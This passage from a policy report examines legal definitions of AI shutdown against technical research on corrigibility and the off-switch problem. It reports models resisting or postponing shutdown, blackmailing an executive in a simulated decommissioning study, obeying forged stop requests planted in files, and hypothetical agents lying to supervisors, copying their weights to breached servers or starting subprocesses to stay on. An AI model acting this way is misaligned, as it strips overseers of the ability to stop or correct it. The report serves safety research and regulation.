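Anthropic has committed to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A deletion order would override this voluntary commitment, but the commitment makes accidental loss of evidence less likely. It also leaves retired models available for someone to restart or steal. The duties to preserve and to delete could conflict if a model trained on unlawfully obtained data later caused an incident. The sensible order is to preserve the model securely, investigate, and then delete it, but no American law requires that sequence.

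### Restarting

Anthropic's models came back gradually. On June 26, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's own services. The cloud companies were to restore access later. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

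The main technical condition seems to have been a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but that it also increases the number of harmless programming requests that are blocked. Nobody had published a target beforehand, so if the classifier had blocked 95 percent, neither Anthropic nor its customers could have known whether that was enough.

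Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for such bypasses. It would score how much ability a bypass adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A regulator could use a scale like this to suspend a model when a bypass scored above a certain level and restore it once the score fell. The companies are drafting the scale for their own responses, though, and a regulator would need to check their scoring.

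The OpenAI prototype had no publicly known restart conditions. OpenAI could presumably return it to researchers whenever it chose, just as it decided for itself when to end its later pauses in training.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database provides context for the two cases, although its data end in May 2026 and include neither. Of the 1,213 incidents he analyzed, 972 (80 percent) involved no stop. He counted a stop only if it came before the harm was complete, so the 972 include incidents in which someone withdrew the system afterward. In 2016, for instance, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and continued its patrol. Perez recorded no stop, even though the mall took its robots out of use within days.

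Private decisions, such as withdrawing a product, were the most common of the 241 stops, accounting for 76. Agencies or executives ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. The rest were infrastructure cutoffs and built-in technical stops, the two smallest groups, so an off switch in the narrow sense was the least common way for a harmful system to stop.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. He found none in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but some necessary element was missing:

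| | Incidents | Share in which legal or institutional authority was missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 632 | 80% |
| Systems that were not agents | 538 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 59 | 58% |
| Agents | 35 | 14% |

The pattern reversed for agents, where the missing element was usually technical. This supports a capability duty like SB 1047's, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. Of the 30 agents without a technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots, and only six were software agents, the kind that attacked Hugging Face. Perez found only two examples of resistance to being stopped in the whole set, a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer and a chatbot that resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it.

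Agents were also stopped more often, in 32 percent of incidents compared with 18 percent for other systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of agents or because agents are more dangerous.

The coding may contain errors. Perez had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex code the incidents without seeing each other's answers, and he settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance. The models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Their agreement doesn't prove they were right, since Perez rechecked 24 harder cases in which they had agreed and changed the coding of five.

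The division between legal and technical gaps is the least secure result. Perez has no measure of how often the models agreed on it, and he used a rule that counted harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. If more than 190 of the 506 gaps he classified as legal were technical, most gaps would be technical. The finding that most harmful systems kept running is much more secure, since resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share from 80 percent to about 86 percent.

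## Do the legal definitions match the technical notions of shutdown?

The legal definitions only partly match the technical notions of shutdown. The legal definitions concern what a company or an official can do to a model, while the technical notions mostly concern how an AI system would behave when somebody tries to stop it. A developer could satisfy either without satisfying the other.

Technical research on shutdown starts from an argument that the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that pursues a goal will usually achieve more of it by staying on, so avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, even if nobody gave the agent an instinct for survival.

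### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know exactly how much the action would help or harm the human. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch, or turn itself off. Its only aim is to benefit the human.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. If the human always judges correctly, waiting has an expected value of 8, because the human will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. The robot therefore does better by waiting and leaving the off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than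 the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or harm.

The robot has less incentive to wait for permission when the human makes mistakes. If the human in this example chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the robot does better by acting without permission when the error rate is above one in three. A robot that is certain what the human wants gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human might err. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch.

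### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may also learn to avoid interruptions. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each trip along a river and 7 for each trip over a hill. Its operator stops it on half of the river trips for safety, and a stopped trip earns nothing. The river route now averages 5 points, so the robot may learn to avoid it or to disable the switch that stops it.

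Perez summarizes work from 2016 by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort its learning in this way. A safely interruptible robot would go on valuing the river route at 10, as though nobody would interrupt it again. Some standard learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property, and others need only a small change. Q-learning has it because it judges each action by the best next step available, even if an interruption forces the agent to take a different one. But the result assumes that the interruption works, and concerns only what the agent learns from it.

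### Corrigible agents

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set a much wider standard. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At a minimum, it must:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least report them
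- preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems

They then tried to write a goal for an agent with a shutdown button. The goal had to make the agent shut down when someone pressed the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause a press. The agent should create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

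The obvious design gives the agent its normal goal until someone presses the button, then rewards it for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that if this reward is too low, the agent has reason to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent has reason to provoke one, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Setting the reward equal to the value of continuing with the normal goal can make the agent indifferent to the button. But Soares and colleagues did not show that any design they examined meets all the conditions, and they left the problem open.

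### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more general. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. (Words like "prefer" imply nothing about feelings here. It is enough that the agent acts as if it had preferences.)

Suppose an agent believes that its shutdown button has a 50 percent chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10 percent if the agent tries to prevent a press, and 90 percent if the agent tries to cause one. The agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4.

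| Action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| Try to prevent a press | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 |
| Try to cause a press | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 |

Under Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers one outcome will act to bring it about. An agent that prefers staying on to shutting down will therefore try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. If it instead valued shutting down at 10 and staying on at 4, it would try to get the button pressed.

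The theorem doesn't require numerical values. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) restates the theorem's assumptions as six conditions. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It favors higher chances of better outcomes. It is indifferent to moving probability between outcomes it ranks equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

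The Second Theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of the two outcomes. According to the Third, an agent patient enough to be useful will make a sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more. In the example, preventing the press gains the agent 2.4. If that gain were ten steps away, an agent that discounted the future by 10 percent a step would give up as much as about 0.8 for it, while one that discounted by 1 percent would give up as much as nearly 2.2.

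These results imply that an agent can be relied on to leave the shutdown button alone only if it breaks at least one of the conditions. They don't prove that a particular model will resist shutdown. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly train a useful agent to break and that would clearly help if broken.

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He argues that a request to stop is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and tampering with the button. Such an agent may stop when asked even if it would otherwise rather continue. This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast for models trained to follow instructions. But it works only if the training has succeeded and still holds in an emergency, which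 a regulator can't take for granted.

### A willing model and a capable developer

Corrigibility is a property of an agent, while a full shutdown under SB 1047 is something a developer must be able to do. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which almost certainly has no information that people could turn it off and no means of preventing them. Whether it stops depends only on them, so a developer could easily meet a duty to be able to shut down such a system, even though nobody has made it corrigible. A developer could also fail that duty with a corrigible model, for example if the model would stop whenever anyone asked but nobody on duty had the password to the servers.

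The legal and technical notions of shutdown overlap once a model can interfere with its own shutdown. A developer whose model can disable the shutdown mechanism doesn't really have the capability that SB 1047 required, so the model's behavior matters legally even though it isn't part of the definition. The California committee's decision to let developers comply through hardware was sensible, since researchers didn't know how to build corrigible models.

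Some later proposals would build obedience into the agent's goals. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) require that once someone gives the shutdown instruction, blocking it is always worse than some other option. Perez explains that an ordinary scale of values can't express this rule, because the penalty for disobedience would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer instead has to rank the shutdown instruction above every other objective.

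Another proposal would train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes a reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that this makes them less useful. He describes an agent that collects coins in a small grid and can extend its run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent extends its run to collect more coins, while the indifferent agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the extra time would bring. If legislators required this design, agents would be less useful for every task where more time helps.

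### One agent and many copies

The formal models have one agent and one button. SB 1047's definition may cover thousands of instances in several data centers.

This makes the legal definition more realistic, but also creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to predict behavior. The basic argument for resistance is that an agent can't finish its task after a shutdown. If another instance will finish the task, that argument gives the first instance little reason to resist. It gives much more reason to resist a shutdown of every instance at once, which is the one the law cares about. A test that stops a single instance may therefore underestimate resistance to a full shutdown. (This is a conjecture, and it assumes an agent that pursues the outcome of its task, not one that merely tries to complete it personally.)

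Instances can also help one another, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so a developer can't assume that a thousand instances will act independently.

### What counts as having stopped

Soares and colleagues assume in their mathematics that the programmers can already say which actions amount to a shutdown. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that defining safe shutdown is "a difficult problem in its own right". Legislators therefore can't take the definition they are missing from this theory, which leaves shutdown undefined just as SB 1047 does "cessation of operation" and the EU AI Act does "a safe state".

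*Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) is somewhat more specific and describes an AI that will "suspend itself safely to disk" when someone presses the button. This fits reasonably well with the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve the weights. It also requires more than cessation of operation, which a developer could achieve by cutting the power halfway through a payment.

Any legal definition of shutdown should distinguish a model's agreement to stop from the shutdown itself. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formalizes the problem with separate variables for the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown. A model can reply that it is stopping while a program it started keeps running, and an operator can end the process while the model is still producing objections.

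Even an agent that always obeys a stop command may depend on the surrounding infrastructure to stop safely. Perez notes that the proposal to rank the stop command above every other objective works only if that infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state.

### Resistance before and after an order

The central problem in the theory of shutdown is that a model may resist it. In the legal texts, resistance is mainly an incident to report or, under the Kill Switch Act's sabotage and concealment triggers, a ground for an emergency order, and both responses come after the model has resisted.

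The theory also covers resistance that comes before anyone decides to stop the agent. Suppose an agent falsely tells its supervisor that stopping it would destroy a week of work, and she decides to leave it running. The agent had no shutdown instruction to sabotage, and a supervisor probably doesn't count as a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism" that it could conceal something from. Once somebody noticed the lie, the bill's broad definition of loss of control might still apply, since nobody intended the agent to keep itself running.

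A statute could fairly easily prohibit an agent from deceiving people, but it would be much harder to write a rule against true statements that the agent chose in order to stay on. If shutting down an agent really would cut power to a hospital, people need the agent to tell them, even though the warning may persuade them not to shut it down.

None of the legal texts specifically addresses an agent that tries to cause its own shutdown, though Soares and colleagues and Thornley both require that an agent not do this. Thorstad drops that requirement because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe. He is right about that case, and a law should allow a model to stop itself when it detects a fault. The dangerous case is an agent that does harm to make people shut it down, and the ordinary rules on harm would cover that.

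### Systems that an agent creates

Corrigibility extends to whatever an agent creates. Carey and Everitt likewise count a shutdown as complete only when the system "and any subagents" have shut down. SB 1047 covers a different set, the derivatives that the developer controls.

If an agent starts ten more instances of itself on its developer's servers, both the legal and technical definitions include them. If it copies its weights to a server it has broken into, the copy is a derivative, but only the technical definition includes it because the developer doesn't control it. If the agent uses another company's model to continue the work, or trains a small new model, that model isn't a copy and so isn't a derivative, even on the developer's own machines. The FRONTIER Act's rule on models trained on the original's outputs is closer to the technical definition.

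Legislators could close part of this gap by requiring developers to record every process their agents start and to be able to stop those processes together with the agent. This duty would depend on what started a process, so nobody would have to decide during an emergency whether the process was a derivative. It could apply only to machines the developer controls, but agents ordinarily work there.

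### Do current models stop when asked?

Thorstad calls an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive so far, and reports that some of the thirteen models they tested often avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their work on a list of math problems. He gives several reasons not to conclude much from it. It was one study of one task, and the task involved no serious harm. After the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. When a team at Google DeepMind told three models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

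The DeepMind result is the best of these reasons because it suggests that unclear instructions, rather than a drive for self-preservation, explain the models' behavior. But a real emergency order may also be short and badly explained, so the problem would still matter to a regulator.

Anthropic put models under more pressure in a study that Perez describes. Leading models facing decommissioning in a simulated company blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96 percent of runs. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, models resisted shutdown at a rate of only about 16 percent, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehavior measured. Perez warns that the dilemmas in such studies are stylized, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how common the behavior is in real use.

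In October, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, published a different kind of test with newer models, *ShutdownMod* (2026). They took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop partway through, and observed how a model responded. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. They ran 63,000 trials across seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten insertion points.

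Biyani and colleagues gave the models a way to check the shutdown request's digital signature, because a real agent may have good reason to ignore a message from a stranger. A model failed if it postponed the shutdown, refused it, or continued the task. The failure rate was 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

They also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In a further test, they hid shutdown requests in files or query results that the model read while working. A model should ignore those, since they don't come from its operator. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

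| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

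Without the check, most models that readily obeyed a genuine request were also easy to fool with a planted one. Perez reports a case outside this experiment in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command that anybody can forge is a security vulnerability, but neither SB 1047's definition nor the Kill Switch Act's list of capabilities requires a developer to authenticate the command.

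On SWE-chat, about 61 percent of the failures happened even though the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its work was finished but not yet submitted. When a message told it to stop because it had nearly used up its computing budget, it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These explanations seem to be more about finishing the task than about survival, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its behavior.

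The experiment addresses part of Thorstad's complaint because it covers many tasks and several ways of asking a model to stop. It also supports his caution, since most of the models nearly always stopped when they could verify the request. The failure rates on the two benchmarks probably overstate lasting resistance. The researchers recorded one response there, plus a second if the model checked the signature, so they counted an agent that would have stopped a step later the same as one that would have continued for hours.

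A developer that has to stop every instance can't rely on asking, because even a low rate of ignoring the request can matter when there are many instances. If a developer sends a stop request to 1,200 agents, roughly the number in OpenAI's July test, and each has a 0.3 percent chance of continuing, between three and four will continue on average. If their responses are independent, the chance that all 1,200 stop is less than 3 percent. Real responses probably aren't independent, because instances of one model tend to behave alike on similar tasks, but this could just as well mean that dozens continue together.

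### Controls outside the model

Perez also concludes from the experiments that a stop has to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around, because an instruction, however firmly worded, is only one more consideration for the model. On this view, legislators are right to regulate servers, accounts and permissions. An inspector can check who holds a password, but nobody can yet certify that a model is corrigible by reading its weights.

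Outside controls can also act before anybody notices a problem. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. If experience shows that sequences of 99 actions carry very low risk, a regulator might allow 100, and later perhaps more. The limit wouldn't require the agent's cooperation as long as the program that carries out its actions also counts them. The rule would be crude, since an agent can do a lot of damage in 100 actions, while a much longer task such as sorting a million photographs can be harmless. But the agent would stop by default when it reached the limit, and someone would have to decide to let it continue.

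Soares and colleagues are skeptical of relying on such restraints. They write that it "seems unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system smarter than its creators might find a way around limits that looked solid to them. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, instead of designing a toaster that doesn't burn it.

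This is a strong argument about how to build very capable agents, but a weaker one about what the law should require now. A developer can try to build a corrigible model and also keep the off switch outside it, and the outside switch matters more if the model turns out not to be corrigible. The argument becomes much stronger as agents gain access to the systems meant to restrain them. OpenAI's test environment in July was an outside control that failed. If an agent administers the servers it runs on, the power supply may be the only outside control its developer still has over those machines.

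### Compliance on paper

The opposing view is that a company could satisfy a capability duty with a written procedure and a button that works in a demonstration, even if the model could defeat the shutdown in practice. SB 1047 was open to this criticism because it required no trial shutdown. A court might well have ruled that a company whose model could defeat the shutdown lacked the required capability, but only after the shutdown had failed.

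For most present-day uses, a demonstration that a shutdown button works is probably good evidence that it would work in an emergency. A chatbot without tools, for example, can't do anything to the server that runs it. The evidence is weaker for agents with broad permissions, especially those that can write and run code, start other agents or change access rights, because a demonstration with a cooperative model shows little about whether the button would work if the model resisted.

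It would be better to require developers to prove that they can shut a model down externally when it does not cooperate than to require proof that the model is corrigible. Nobody knows how to prove corrigibility, so requiring it would either ban capable agents or, more likely, lead developers to produce confident reports that mean little.

### A legal test of shutdown

Such a test could be written in fairly ordinary language. To pass, a developer would have to end every instance of the model on machines it controls, and every process those instances had started there, within a stated time after an authorized person gave an authenticated command. The shutdown would have to work whether or not the model complied. The inspector would confirm it from processor activity, account records and network traffic, and would ignore any model output about whether it had stopped. For systems whose sudden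 loss could hurt people, the developer would also have to show that the system had reached a safe state defined in advance.

To make the test meaningful, the developer should run it on a version of the model deliberately instructed or trained to keep working. Biyani and colleagues recommend that future versions of their own experiment use models trained to misbehave. A legal test would need to run such a model in a secure copy of the real system, with the same permissions and tools. It should also include forged commands, because a shutdown mechanism also fails if unauthorized people can trigger it.

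A regulator would have to decide how many trials are enough. If a stop works in all of 300 independent trials, one can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. Lowering that figure to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials. Repeating the same situation 3,000 times wouldn't count, because the trials would not be independent. Biyani and colleagues calculated their margins of error by task for this reason, since their 3,000 responses per model on each dataset came from only 50 tasks or sessions.

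Much of this would be cheap for a developer that already has good controls. Rehearsing on the live service would be expensive, but no copy reproduces that service perfectly. A developer could rehearse a shutdown at one data center at a time, when traffic is low and with notice to hospitals and other critical customers, but this would not prove that all the data centers can stop at once.

A separate measure of willingness would still be useful as a warning. If a new model ignored verified stop requests five times as often as the last one, its developer should want to know before release, even if the outside controls work perfectly. But the willingness measure should not count toward passing. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant in their test. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes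 a test. The researchers asked two other AI models to estimate how likely a transcript was to come from an evaluation, and the average score was above 0.9 for both benchmarks. For real developers' sessions, the average rose from 0.43 before the shutdown exchange to 0.79 with it included, so the request itself made the sessions look much more like tests.
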